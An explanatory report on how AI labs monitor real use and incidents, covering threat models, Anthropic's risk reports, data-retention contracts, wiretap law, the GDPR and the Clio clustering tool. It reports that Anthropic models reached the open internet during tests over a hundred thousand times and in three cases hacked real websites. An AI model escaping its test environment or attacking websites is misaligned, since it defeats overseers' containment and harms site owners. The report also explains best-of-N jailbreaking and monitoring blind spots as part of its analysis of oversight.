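# How AI labs learn from real use and incidents, and how privacy and liability law limit it

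## What labs record and why their risk estimates rest on assumptions

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Customers use a model through a chat application or through an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model. Either way, the requests usually pass through servers that the lab or a business partner runs, so the lab can keep a record, at least for a time, of much of what people do with its products. Labs also publish estimates of how likely those products are to contribute to severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. They base these estimates mainly on tests before release and expert opinion, and only to a small extent on records of actual use.

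Law accounts for some of that gap. Privacy law limits which records a lab may keep and who may read them, and liability law can make a lab liable for dangers it found, or should have found, in its records. The rest comes from cost, competition and the volume of text.

### The records

Labs collect usage data, which are records of what users and agents did with a deployed system. Most of these records are conversations, including what people typed or uploaded and what the model answered. When a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools instead of only replying, it also leaves an action log of the commands it ran, the pages it opened and the files it changed. Usage data also includes account data, such as payment details and log-in times. Labs run classifiers, which are models that label a conversation or an action as, for example, a likely breach of policy, and can store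 the scores as usage data too. Labs also have records that are not usage data, namely complaints from users and staff logs of internal tests, in which no customer takes part.

Who holds which record depends on how a model reaches its users. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sorted the records by position in the supply chain. OpenAI develops its models, hosts them and runs ChatGPT, so it has the full record of a ChatGPT conversation. Duolingo, the language-learning company, built an application on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo receives its users' data, and the host processes the same traffic, which its customers expect it to keep confidential. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with the hardware can run a copy that the developer can't monitor.

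Most usage data concerns ordinary work. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that building web and mobile applications accounted for over 10% of a random sample of one million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application.

An incident is an event in which the use or behaviour of an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had reached the open internet during tests that should have kept them off it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this happened 141,006 times, including three incidents in which a model hacked real websites.

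A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Next Web article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, contractors' chats with Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. This may have been a near miss or something worse, depending on what the chats contain, and people or a classifier have to review them to find out.

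### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a description of who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by which steps, and how likely each step is. In one invented example, a man uses a chatbot to cheat people on dating sites. He opens an account and asks the chatbot for a believable life story and some opening messages, perhaps claiming that he is writing a novel. He sends the messages to forty people on a dating site. Five reply, and he pastes their replies into the chatbot and asks how to answer. Weeks later he tells one of them about a hospital bill. She transfers the money, and he moves it abroad.

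The lab can see the new account, the requests and the pasted replies. Five different correspondents in one novelist's chat history might well look suspicious. But the dating site has the sent messages, and the banks have the record of the transfer. The lab can count attempts, but it doesn't know whether the victim paid, so it has to base the success rate on police statistics, victim surveys or a guess.

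It also cannot see what the man would have done without the chatbot. That matters because the model is judged by its uplift, meaning how much it raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful act compared with other available means. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), a collection of misuse cases, the company's investigators judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth that AI gave an attacker. Logs can show how fast and how widely someone worked with the model, but the investigators must also estimate how the same person works without it, which no chat log records.

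There are many cases of fraud, and other institutions hold the figures that labs lack. But terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and those attacks caused limited casualties, so a lab has almost no cases from which to estimate the probability of each step toward a pandemic weapon.

### From threat model to threshold

Labs have dealt with this by writing rules about what a model can do, which they can test, instead of what people do with it. The documents containing these rules are called frontier safety frameworks or policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, which the research organisation METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new protection.

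Labs set capability thresholds by working backwards from harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for them. OpenAI keeps a threat model, approved by an internal advisory group, for each category of risk it tracks. One resulting threshold, which OpenAI labels "High", is met roughly when a model gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021.

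Before release, staff test whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the framework calls for safeguards, such as blocking dangerous answers with classifiers and strengthening security around the weights. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions for holding back a release. Some also provide for tests during training and after release, but these are still tests of the model, run by the lab or its contractors.

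The frameworks differ in how much they use numbers. Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative because it considers the assessment of such risks still young, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Even with benchmarks, somebody has to judge which score is dangerous.

### One risk report, input by input

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) shows fairly exactly what goes into an estimate. It was the first report under version 3 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. That policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts, so it sets no threshold for the dating fraudster. Anthropic (2026) described the new reports on its policy updates page as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February report gives its estimates in words. For chemical and biological weapons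 of known types, the report calls the contribution to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

| Input to that estimate | What Anthropic reported | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 63% with Claude, 25% with the internet alone; 2.53 times, against a threshold of 2.8 | Measured, with graders applying a rubric |
| Virology tasks for AI agents | 0.89 and 0.912, against a threshold of 0.8 | Measured |
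| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | Substantially more risk in parts of the process, with critical errors remaining | Expert judgement |
| Who would attack, and by what route | Small groups with modest resources; pandemic agents the priority | Expert consultation |
| How long an attacker needs the model | Dozens of queries over weeks, if not months | Assumption |
| Whether ways round the classifiers are in circulation | No publicly known universal method since May 2025 | Bug bounty, red-teaming and searches of the web |

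The strongest item is the trial, in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, with its safeguards removed. Specialists at Deloitte graded the plans and found critical failures in every one. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report, because it reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where the need for stronger safeguards is in doubt, and Opus 4.6 gets those safeguards anyway. This is a sensible way to decide about safeguards, but it means the trial does not measure how much the current model adds to an attacker's chances. Anthropic concedes that its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, that it does not know how skilled attackers would be, and that experts disagree about how much hands-on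 laboratory knowledge matters.

The assumption about time matters more. Because Anthropic expects an attacker to need sustained help, it worries most about jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that work across many questions without making the answers worse. It treats brief or partial jailbreaks as less serious. But it acknowledges that it has no confident view on whether someone could get a full plan in one session and then carry on alone. Conversation records could at least partly show how long people persist with a forbidden project and whether they come back after a refusal.

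Those records hardly enter the risk estimate. In 2024 Anthropic planned to add slower, more thorough classifiers that would review conversations afterward, and in 2025 it described such offline monitoring as a possible way to catch jailbreaks in practice or measure how often people find them. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" the measure because it had not found it actionable enough. The published text of the chapter, parts of which Anthropic redacted, contains no count of flagged or blocked requests. Anthropic does learn from use in other ways, which improve the filter but don't show how large the risk is. According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, it regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers in light of how people use the models.

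The chapter on automated research relies on judgement even where it has figures. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if Claude Opus 4.6 had scored below 0.6 on one set of research tasks, a threshold chosen by the designer of the tests. The model scored 0.613. Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better tooling. None thought so, and the company rated the risk very low. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

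In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, ones that act against what their developers intend, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Cyberattacks are not among the policy's four threat models, but according to rud.is' reading in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they led to more of the changes in the August report, including a decision on data retention, than anything else did.

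Anthropic's own logs already contained evidence of the test incidents. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to the company that the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic did not begin reviewing its test transcripts until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic then extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The change does not apply to customers' conversations.

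### Why tests before release cannot predict use

Stein and colleagues (2024) argued that information from before release cannot fully predict what a system does in the world, because the risk arises from how people use it and from what surrounds it. For example, a model connected to a new tool can do things that nobody tested. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, add that the protections in a lab's own chat application may be missing when another company uses the model through the API, and that little published research covers how widely or how well such companies put protections in place. Tamkin and colleagues also point out that tests can only find the issues that someone thinks to look for.

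As a remedy, Stein and colleagues propose linking information on where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and near misses follow. They point to drug regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration tracks a medicine's effects after approval and can add warnings or withdraw it. Their examples also show that collecting reports is not enough. Incident reporting in hospitals works best when it is paired with standard corrective actions, and accident investigation has sharply cut transport deaths only in high-income countries.

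Labs have good reason to rely on tests before release for the last step of the threat model, because they cannot wait for an engineered pandemic to learn how often one would occur. Anthropic gives the possible lack of early warning signs as one reason for putting this threat first. But the earlier steps (who asks, how long they keep trying, and how often a safeguard stops them) happen many times on the lab's servers, so the lab has much less reason to rely on assumptions about them instead of observing them.

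### The four obstacles, and the one left out

Tamkin and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, named four reasons why labs find it hard to analyse and share usage data. Users confide personal and business matters to these systems, so reading the records intrudes on their privacy. Reviewing the records is repetitive and sometimes distressing. Published figures could give competitors information about a lab's customers. And with millions of messages a day, a human team could read only a small fraction.

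Anthropic built Clio to better protect privacy, reduce the strain on reviewers and analyse conversations at scale. It uses AI models to summarise and group conversations so that staff see only patterns. The published results excluded all business customers, including everyone using the API.

Tamkin and colleagues do not include liability in their list, and Stein and colleagues do not include it among the challenges for governments, which are privacy, cost and independence, the misuse of published information, and commercial sensitivity. Tamkin and colleagues were introducing a technical system, and software can do little about lawsuits, so the omission says little about what worries a lab's management. Strauss and colleagues call the secrecy around usage logs an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure, because detailed logs can reveal bias, leaks of private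 data or manipulation. They think outside access will probably require legal safe harbours. If a lab reads its records and finds a problem, a court may later ask what it did about it.

Strauss and colleagues also tried to measure how much published research deals with deployment. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability, with help from a language model. Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for keywords in eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and attempts to influence users' behaviour. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The search found 67 corporate papers, 4% of the companies' output, and 217 academic papers,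 6% of the universities' output. Six of the corporate papers were about behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' research on generative AI, most of which has nothing to do with safety, and the universities' share is only slightly higher. The keywords identify topics, so a paper on a financial benchmark can match even if it studies no real users. The abstract of *Clio*, a study of a million real conversations, contains none of the search terms that Strauss and colleagues list. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, they lacked 92 abstracts, and they left out system cards, the safety documents that labs issue with new models. The count also excludes any work that labs don't publish.

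The count also stops in March 2025. Anthropic has since run a pilot in which outside researchers studied Claude usage without seeing raw conversations. The data and the computation stayed on Anthropic's servers. The company could object to a publication on the grounds that it compromised user privacy, revealed confidential information, was inaccurate or would help people break the company's rules. Otherwise, the researchers were free to publish findings that Anthropic would not like.

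## Which records a lab may keep and read

The contract under which a customer uses a model determines what the lab stores from a conversation, how long it keeps the text and who may read it, and these terms limit what the lab can learn. Privacy law then limits what the lab may do with the stored text, and American and European law do this in quite different ways.

### What the contracts allow

Most of the storage periods in the table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's API documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Anthropic's *Covered Models*. A court can override these periods by ordering a lab to preserve its logs.

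| Contract | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Consumer chat, training allowed | A copy detached from the account can survive deletion | De-identified copy for up to 5 years |
| Business workspace | As long as the employer or its staff choose, then up to 30 days | At least 30 days for the strongest models |
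| API | 30 days by default | 30 days by default |
| API with zero data retention | No text, except images flagged as possible child abuse | No text, but not normally available for the strongest models |

For ChatGPT's consumer plans, OpenAI says authorised staff and outside contractors may open a conversation for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. Allowing training therefore lets these staff and contractors read more chats in which nobody suspects abuse. OpenAI logs every access.

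If Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Once the text is deleted, the company can still count the old flags but can no longer check whether they were right.

Under Google's terms in 2025, the consumer Gemini app deleted a user's activity after 18 months by default. Google kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, but detached them from the account. On the paid Gemini API, Google kept prompts and answers for 55 days to look for abuse and did not use them to improve its products. On the API's free tier, Google used them to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them.

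Business contracts give more control to the employer. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business workspaces by default, and administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu decide how long conversations are kept, as OpenAI explained when it responded to the New York Times' demands for chat logs. If an employer sets a short period, OpenAI has few past conversations to review.

On the API, OpenAI writes prompts, answers and classifier results into abuse-monitoring logs. It may keep them beyond 30 days if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have their text left out of these logs in two ways. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI still stores whatever a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file. Zero data retention also switches off storage on the features that support it, but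 OpenAI may still store data when a customer uses an unsupported feature. In both cases, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

### Zero data retention and the strongest models

Under zero data retention, the lab does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering. Companies in regulated industries want this because their industries' rules govern who may see a patient's record or a client's legal papers. In 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it as standard for its strongest models, while OpenAI kept it.

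Since 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' data retention on every platform that offers these "covered models". The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. By November 2026 there were six covered models, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, customers with zero data retention can keep using older models under their existing terms, but need express authorisation to use a covered model without retention.

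Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company retains data because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. A classifier that judges each request alone and keeps no record of it may miss the series. Anthropic adds that its classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. This is a marked change from February, when the company played down offline monitoring as a defence against biological misuse, although the new examples come largely from cyberattacks.

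By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the text kept under this rule. If an automated system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and the access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic still expected customers to dislike the rule. It wrote in its August risk report that the decision would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

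In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI accepted that serious risks may appear only across several interactions but proposed a different remedy, Private Safety Processing. The customer's text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under keys that only the customer holds, and automated systems look for patterns in it. When there is an alert, OpenAI receives its category and severity, but OpenAI staff don't get the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for instance to appeal. OpenAI also offers zero data retention to eligible API customers it approves for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

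OpenAI can make exceptions to this promise. It can notify a customer in writing that a model is ineligible for zero data retention, and may then keep that customer's text in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent what it calls "severe risk activity", it may also let staff read whatever its classifiers flag. The two labs' policies are therefore more alike than their announcements suggest. Anthropic requires retention for everyone who uses a covered model but grants exceptions, and OpenAI offers zero retention to customers it approves but can withdraw it.

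In September Anthropic announced a system that can keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for stolen log-in details. Flags go straight to the customer, whose staff can review them without anyone at Anthropic taking part. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications.

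A bank's security team is well placed to judge whether a colleague's odd requests were legitimate. But if the reviewer works for the customer, the lab loses a way to check its own classifier. OpenAI, for example, can count the alerts in each category, but it can't tell how many were false unless customers choose to tell it. Customer review is also a poor way to catch a customer that is itself the attacker.

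When a cloud company resells a model, that company may hold the records instead of the lab. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, resells other firms' models through its Bedrock service. Under one setting, AWS writes no requests or answers to lasting storage and shares nothing with the model's maker, according to its *Data retention*. Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could not choose that setting. In June AWS required them to permit data sharing with the models' maker, Anthropic, although Anthropic told customers that the retained data would stay in AWS. For Fable 5.1, AWS kept the text for human safety review within its own systems and no longer required sharing with Anthropic, according to its launch post, reposted as HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Anthropic may learn of misuse found in that review only if AWS reports it.

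With downloaded open weights, such as those of OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma, only the person or company running the copy has any records.

### American wiretap law

Congress and the California legislature wrote their wiretap laws in the 1960s, mainly to stop people from listening in on other people's calls. The federal Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986, forbids intercepting the contents of a communication in transit. The Act lets a party to a conversation record it, and lets an outsider intercept it with one party's prior consent. Neither may do so in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong. A company that provides a communication service may also intercept messages when it must do so to run the service or to protect its own rights and property.

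California's Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter. It requires everyone in the conversation to consent, and it also applies to a company that helps an outsider listen. An injured person can claim $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the damages would be $5 billion, which gives companies a reason to settle even doubtful claims.

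If OpenAI scanned ChatGPT conversations for signs of weapons work, it could argue that it is a party to those conversations, and so free to record and examine them, because its servers receive each message and its software answers. A plaintiff could reply that a program does not converse in the legal sense, and that OpenAI merely supplies a tool, as the maker of a word processor does. OpenAI might then invoke the provider exception, but it would have to show that a chatbot is a communication service and that searching for weapons work protects OpenAI's own rights or property as well as the public. Courts have not settled these questions, so labs rely heavily on the consent that users give when they accept the terms.

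The lab's position is weaker when people use its model through another company's product. Someone practising Spanish in Duolingo's app is talking to Duolingo, and OpenAI may look like an outsider. Federal trial judges in California have disagreed about such vendors. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the judge treated a vendor that recorded visits to a website as an extension of the site's owner, much like a tape recorder. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge treated a vendor as a third party if it was capable of using the recordings for its own purposes. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a third judge applied the *Javier* test to Google's AI for call centres and let the case continue.

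Under the *Javier* test, a lab that stores its business customers' traffic and searches it for weapons work looks more like an eavesdropper than a lab that neither stores nor checks it. This is because the first lab is using the traffic for a purpose of its own, even though that purpose is safety.

Which law applies also depends on when a lab reads a message. The Wiretap Act covers messages in transit, so a classifier that reads each prompt as it arrives is more likely to fall under it than a search of last week's logs. The Stored Communications Act, a separate federal law, generally lets the provider of a communication service read messages in its own storage but restricts disclosing them to others.

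### The two lawsuits against OpenAI

In May 2026 a ChatGPT user brought a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI had wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. The suit concerns trackers, pieces of code on a web page that report a visitor's actions to another company, often for advertising. On 19 August OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff of the federal court for the Southern District of California to dismiss the suit (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). OpenAI argued that the user had accepted terms and a privacy policy which tell users that information about their use, "including their prompts, may be disclosed to third parties". The motion is the last reported step, so there is no reported ruling on the consent defence or on what OpenAI actually sent.

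OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, describes two kinds of recipient. Vendors process personal data on OpenAI's instructions, and some provide safety services. Marketing partners who are not vendors receive "limited information", partly through cookies. OpenAI's consumer help page also states that the company does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. A user who has read both could reasonably believe that her prompts might go to a vendor but not to Meta. That belief complicates the defence, and it will also matter which version of the policy was in force when she typed the prompts.

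If the claims rest on the wiretap statutes, as suits over trackers in California usually do, federal and California law could give different results. Under federal law, OpenAI could consent to the interception as a party to the communication, unless the plaintiff shows that OpenAI's purpose was wrongful. Under California law, the user must also have consented.

In the second suit, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. They filed it as a proposed class action on 16 September, according to the legal news service Law360 (Konnath, 2026). No later step has been reported, and the allegations remain unproven. OpenAI does tell consumers that authorised contractors may see their content and that it sends selected portions to contractors for annotation and safety purposes.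 The dispute will probably be over whether users could fairly be expected to know this and how much the contractors read.

The suits concern different uses of the same text, and a lab would be wise to separate those uses in its systems as well as its policies. In advertising, a company such as Meta may use the text it receives for its own business, whereas a contractor doing safety review works on the lab's instructions to find harmful use. A ruling that OpenAI's policy did not cover trackers would not affect most safety review, but a ruling that general terms can't count as consent to human reading would affect it much more seriously. The contractor suit may also mix two purposes, since contractors who annotate chats to improve a model are not looking for misuse.

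### European law, applied to a scan for weapons work

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The August version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) relies on the user's consent for personalised advertising but not for safety monitoring. The June version based the monitoring on legal obligation where a law required it and otherwise on OpenAI's legitimate interests. It also cited the vital interests of a user or another person for cases such as alerts about a teenager in danger. European users can therefore refuse personalised advertising, but they can only object to the monitoring, and OpenAI may continue if it has compelling grounds.

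A lab that relies on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test. First, it needs a lawful and real interest, and preventing the use of its product for mass killing plainly is one. Second, the scan must be necessary, so the lab has to explain why a classifier that checks each message and keeps nothing would not be enough. The need to detect best-of-N jailbreaking is a fairly good reason, at least for keeping messages for a few weeks. Third, the lab must weigh its interest against those of its users, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with weapons. A stranger may read a chemistry student's coursework because a classifier wrongly flagged it. Short retention, few reviewers, a record of each access and telling users plainly about the scan all help the lab meet this third step.

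Purpose limitation means that a lab may use data only for the purposes it stated when collecting the data, or for compatible ones. OpenAI's policy lists preventing misuse as a purpose, so the scan serves a stated purpose. If the lab later uses the flags to estimate how often people attempt weapons work, it can argue that this is research, which the GDPR treats as compatible under certain safeguards. It could not easily make the same argument for sending the flags to an insurer.

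The GDPR is stricter about special categories of data, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. It prohibits processing them unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not on the list. But a person who asks about nerve agents may be describing her own poisoning at work, and a scan of all chats will process thousands of private medical details to find one suspicious request. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set. A lab might ask for explicit consent, but a person planning an attack could refuse. It might instead rely on substantial public interest, which requires a basis in EU or national law. The legal case for scanning all chats seems weakest on sensitive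 data. The GDPR also restricts data about criminal offences, and it is debatable whether an unproven flag counts.

The lab must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any scan that is likely to pose a high risk to people, which an automated search of everyone's private chats very probably does. The assessment must describe the scan, justify its scope, and set out the risks to users and the measures to reduce those risks. If the scan looks for weapons work, the assessment should include how many innocent people the classifier is expected to flag. If the risk is still high after those measures, the lab must consult the data protection authority before it starts the scan.

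On the API, the business customer normally decides why its data are processed, and the lab follows the customer's instructions. When the lab searches those data for weapons work, it acts for its own purpose, so it needs its own legal basis and a contract that permits the search.

None of these duties applies to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted draft Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 and opened them for consultation until 30 October (Inside Privacy, 2026). Under the draft, data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person or if that person is neither identified nor identifiable, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026). The same data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this "relative"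 approach to the Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, which takes into account what a particular holder can realistically do with the data.

The result of the test depends on what the scan produces. A list of flagged accounts is personal data. A summary without names is also personal data for the lab if staff can trace it back to an account. Anthropic states in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that its safety version of Clio can make that link, though only a few authorised staff may see the results. A published count of all flagged requests in the EU in a year would normally be anonymous, but a count of three people in Malta who asked about one rare toxin might not be, since a colleague could guess who they were. PPC Land (2026) notes that the draft has a new element on re-identification by inference, the risk in this example.

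The relative approach could help a lab that wants outside researchers to study its records. If the lab removes names and account numbers, the records might be anonymous for a university that has no realistic way of identifying the users. They would remain personal data for the lab, which under *EDPS v SRB* must still tell users who may receive them. Slaughter and May warn that, under the draft, anyone who relies on a legal ban on re-identification, or on a claim that the recipient has no interest in it, will need more evidence. They also find the draft less helpful for processors, the companies that handle data on another's behalf. The GDPR may therefore still apply to a contractor who reviews redacted chats for a lab.

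### How much a lab cannot see

Coverage is the share of all use that a lab is able and allowed to analyse. The figures below are invented and describe a lab that sells through all the usual routes.

| Route | Share of requests | Part the lab can analyse afterwards | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Business workspaces | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| API with 30-day logs | 15% | 100% | 15% |
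| API with zero data retention | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Resale through a cloud company | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 65% |

The lab can search for misuse in 65% of requests. It may be able to use only the 45% that come from consumers for a general study of how people use the model, because contracts that allow a search for misuse don't necessarily allow research.

Suppose that the lab handles 100 million requests and finds 130 cases of serious misuse in the 65 million it can search. Assume for simplicity that it missed none there, so the rate is two cases per million. The lab cannot tell from these 130 cases how many more are in the other 35 million requests. If the rate there is the same, there are 70 more cases, for a total of 200. If it is five times as high, there are 350 more, for a total of 480. If it is a fifth as high, there are 14 more, for a total of 144.

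A difference in either direction is plausible. OpenAI approves customers before granting zero data retention, and a romance fraudster is unlikely to open an account through a hospital. But Anthropic has seen attackers steal or misuse business customers' credentials, and an attacker who knows which accounts leave no lasting record has a reason to want one. Businesses may also run agents that work for hours with access to real systems, so a single case of misuse there could do more damage than one in a consumer chat.

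The lab can still screen the unseen 35% by running classifiers on each request as it arrives, even if it stores nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this under zero data retention. The lab could compare how often the classifiers flag requests on each route to check roughly whether the unseen traffic is worse. But it couldn't reread the flagged requests, and it would still miss attacks spread over many requests.

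Coverage also depends on what the lab counts. An agent can send hundreds of requests in a single task, so a lab that covers 65% of requests might cover 95% of its users but only a small part of its agents' work. The calculation also leaves out downloaded weights, because nobody knows how many requests people send to their own copies. If this lab had published its model's weights, its true coverage would be below 65%, but it could not calculate how far below.

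## Analysing millions of conversations without reading them

Even when contracts and the law let a lab analyse its records, privacy concerns and the number of records prevent staff from reading them all. Labs therefore have AI models read the conversations and show staff only what many conversations have in common. Anthropic published the design of its tool, Clio, in 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Google's tool has a mathematical guarantee of privacy, while OpenAI has sorted conversations into categories set in advance.

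### From a conversation to a cluster

An analyst starts with a sample of conversations and a question, such as what task the user wants done. Anthropic calls this kind of question a facet. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers the question in a sentence, with instructions to leave out names and other private details. For some facets, such as the number of messages in a conversation, an ordinary program is enough.

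Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so sentences with similar meanings are close together. The tool then groups the embeddings into clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, often thousands. The algorithm places that many centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

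The tool deletes any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account limit is needed because one person may have had hundreds of conversations about the same divorce. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads a sample of the one-sentence answers, along with some from outside the cluster for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary. An auditing model then scores the summary from 1 (it could identify an individual) to 5 (it could identify nobody), and the tool removes clusters that score below 3. Finally, the tool arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so staff can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

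Tamkin and colleagues illustrated the process with WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. One user asked why a crew in the online game Roblox would want to play ranked matches when the top crews were online. Clio filed the conversation under "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which contains no details about the player or the crew.

### How well it worked in 2024

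Tamkin and colleagues first tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages. Claude had written each chat to fit one of 20 categories, so the researchers knew where each one belonged. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers gave Clio the 20 categories for this test, so the result shows that it sorts well but is weaker evidence that it would have discovered the categories by itself.

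Accuracy fell to 84% on a further 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues put this down partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the artificial chats worse, and partly to overlap between the categories. A safety team should probably expect accuracy closer to 84%.

Staff also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some requests. It tended to keep the more harmful requests, which is better for safety work than omitting them but can make a conversation look worse than it was.

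To test privacy, the researchers ran the auditing model, which had scored 98% on 1,237 test examples, over a sample of 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the one-sentence summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The test did not include deliberate attempts to make the system leak private information.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the analysis cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the first reading. They assumed about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, per conversation. An agent's action log can be far longer, so the same analysis of agents would cost more.

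### The version for safety staff

The version of Clio that lets a few authorised safety staff link results to accounts has no minimum cluster size and no privacy audit. It also covers some API traffic, but not traffic from customers with zero data retention.

Anthropic's clustering tool once grouped together a large number of requests, from many accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. They found another group of accounts because all of them used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and a third because its traffic suggested that someone was reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their wording enough to get past a search for matching text. Anthropic does not close accounts based on a cluster alone, since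 a cluster can include innocent users.

Clio also helps when staff don't yet know what to look for. Anthropic ran it after the October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related accounts Anthropic removed had used Claude for ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which the company's rules forbid.

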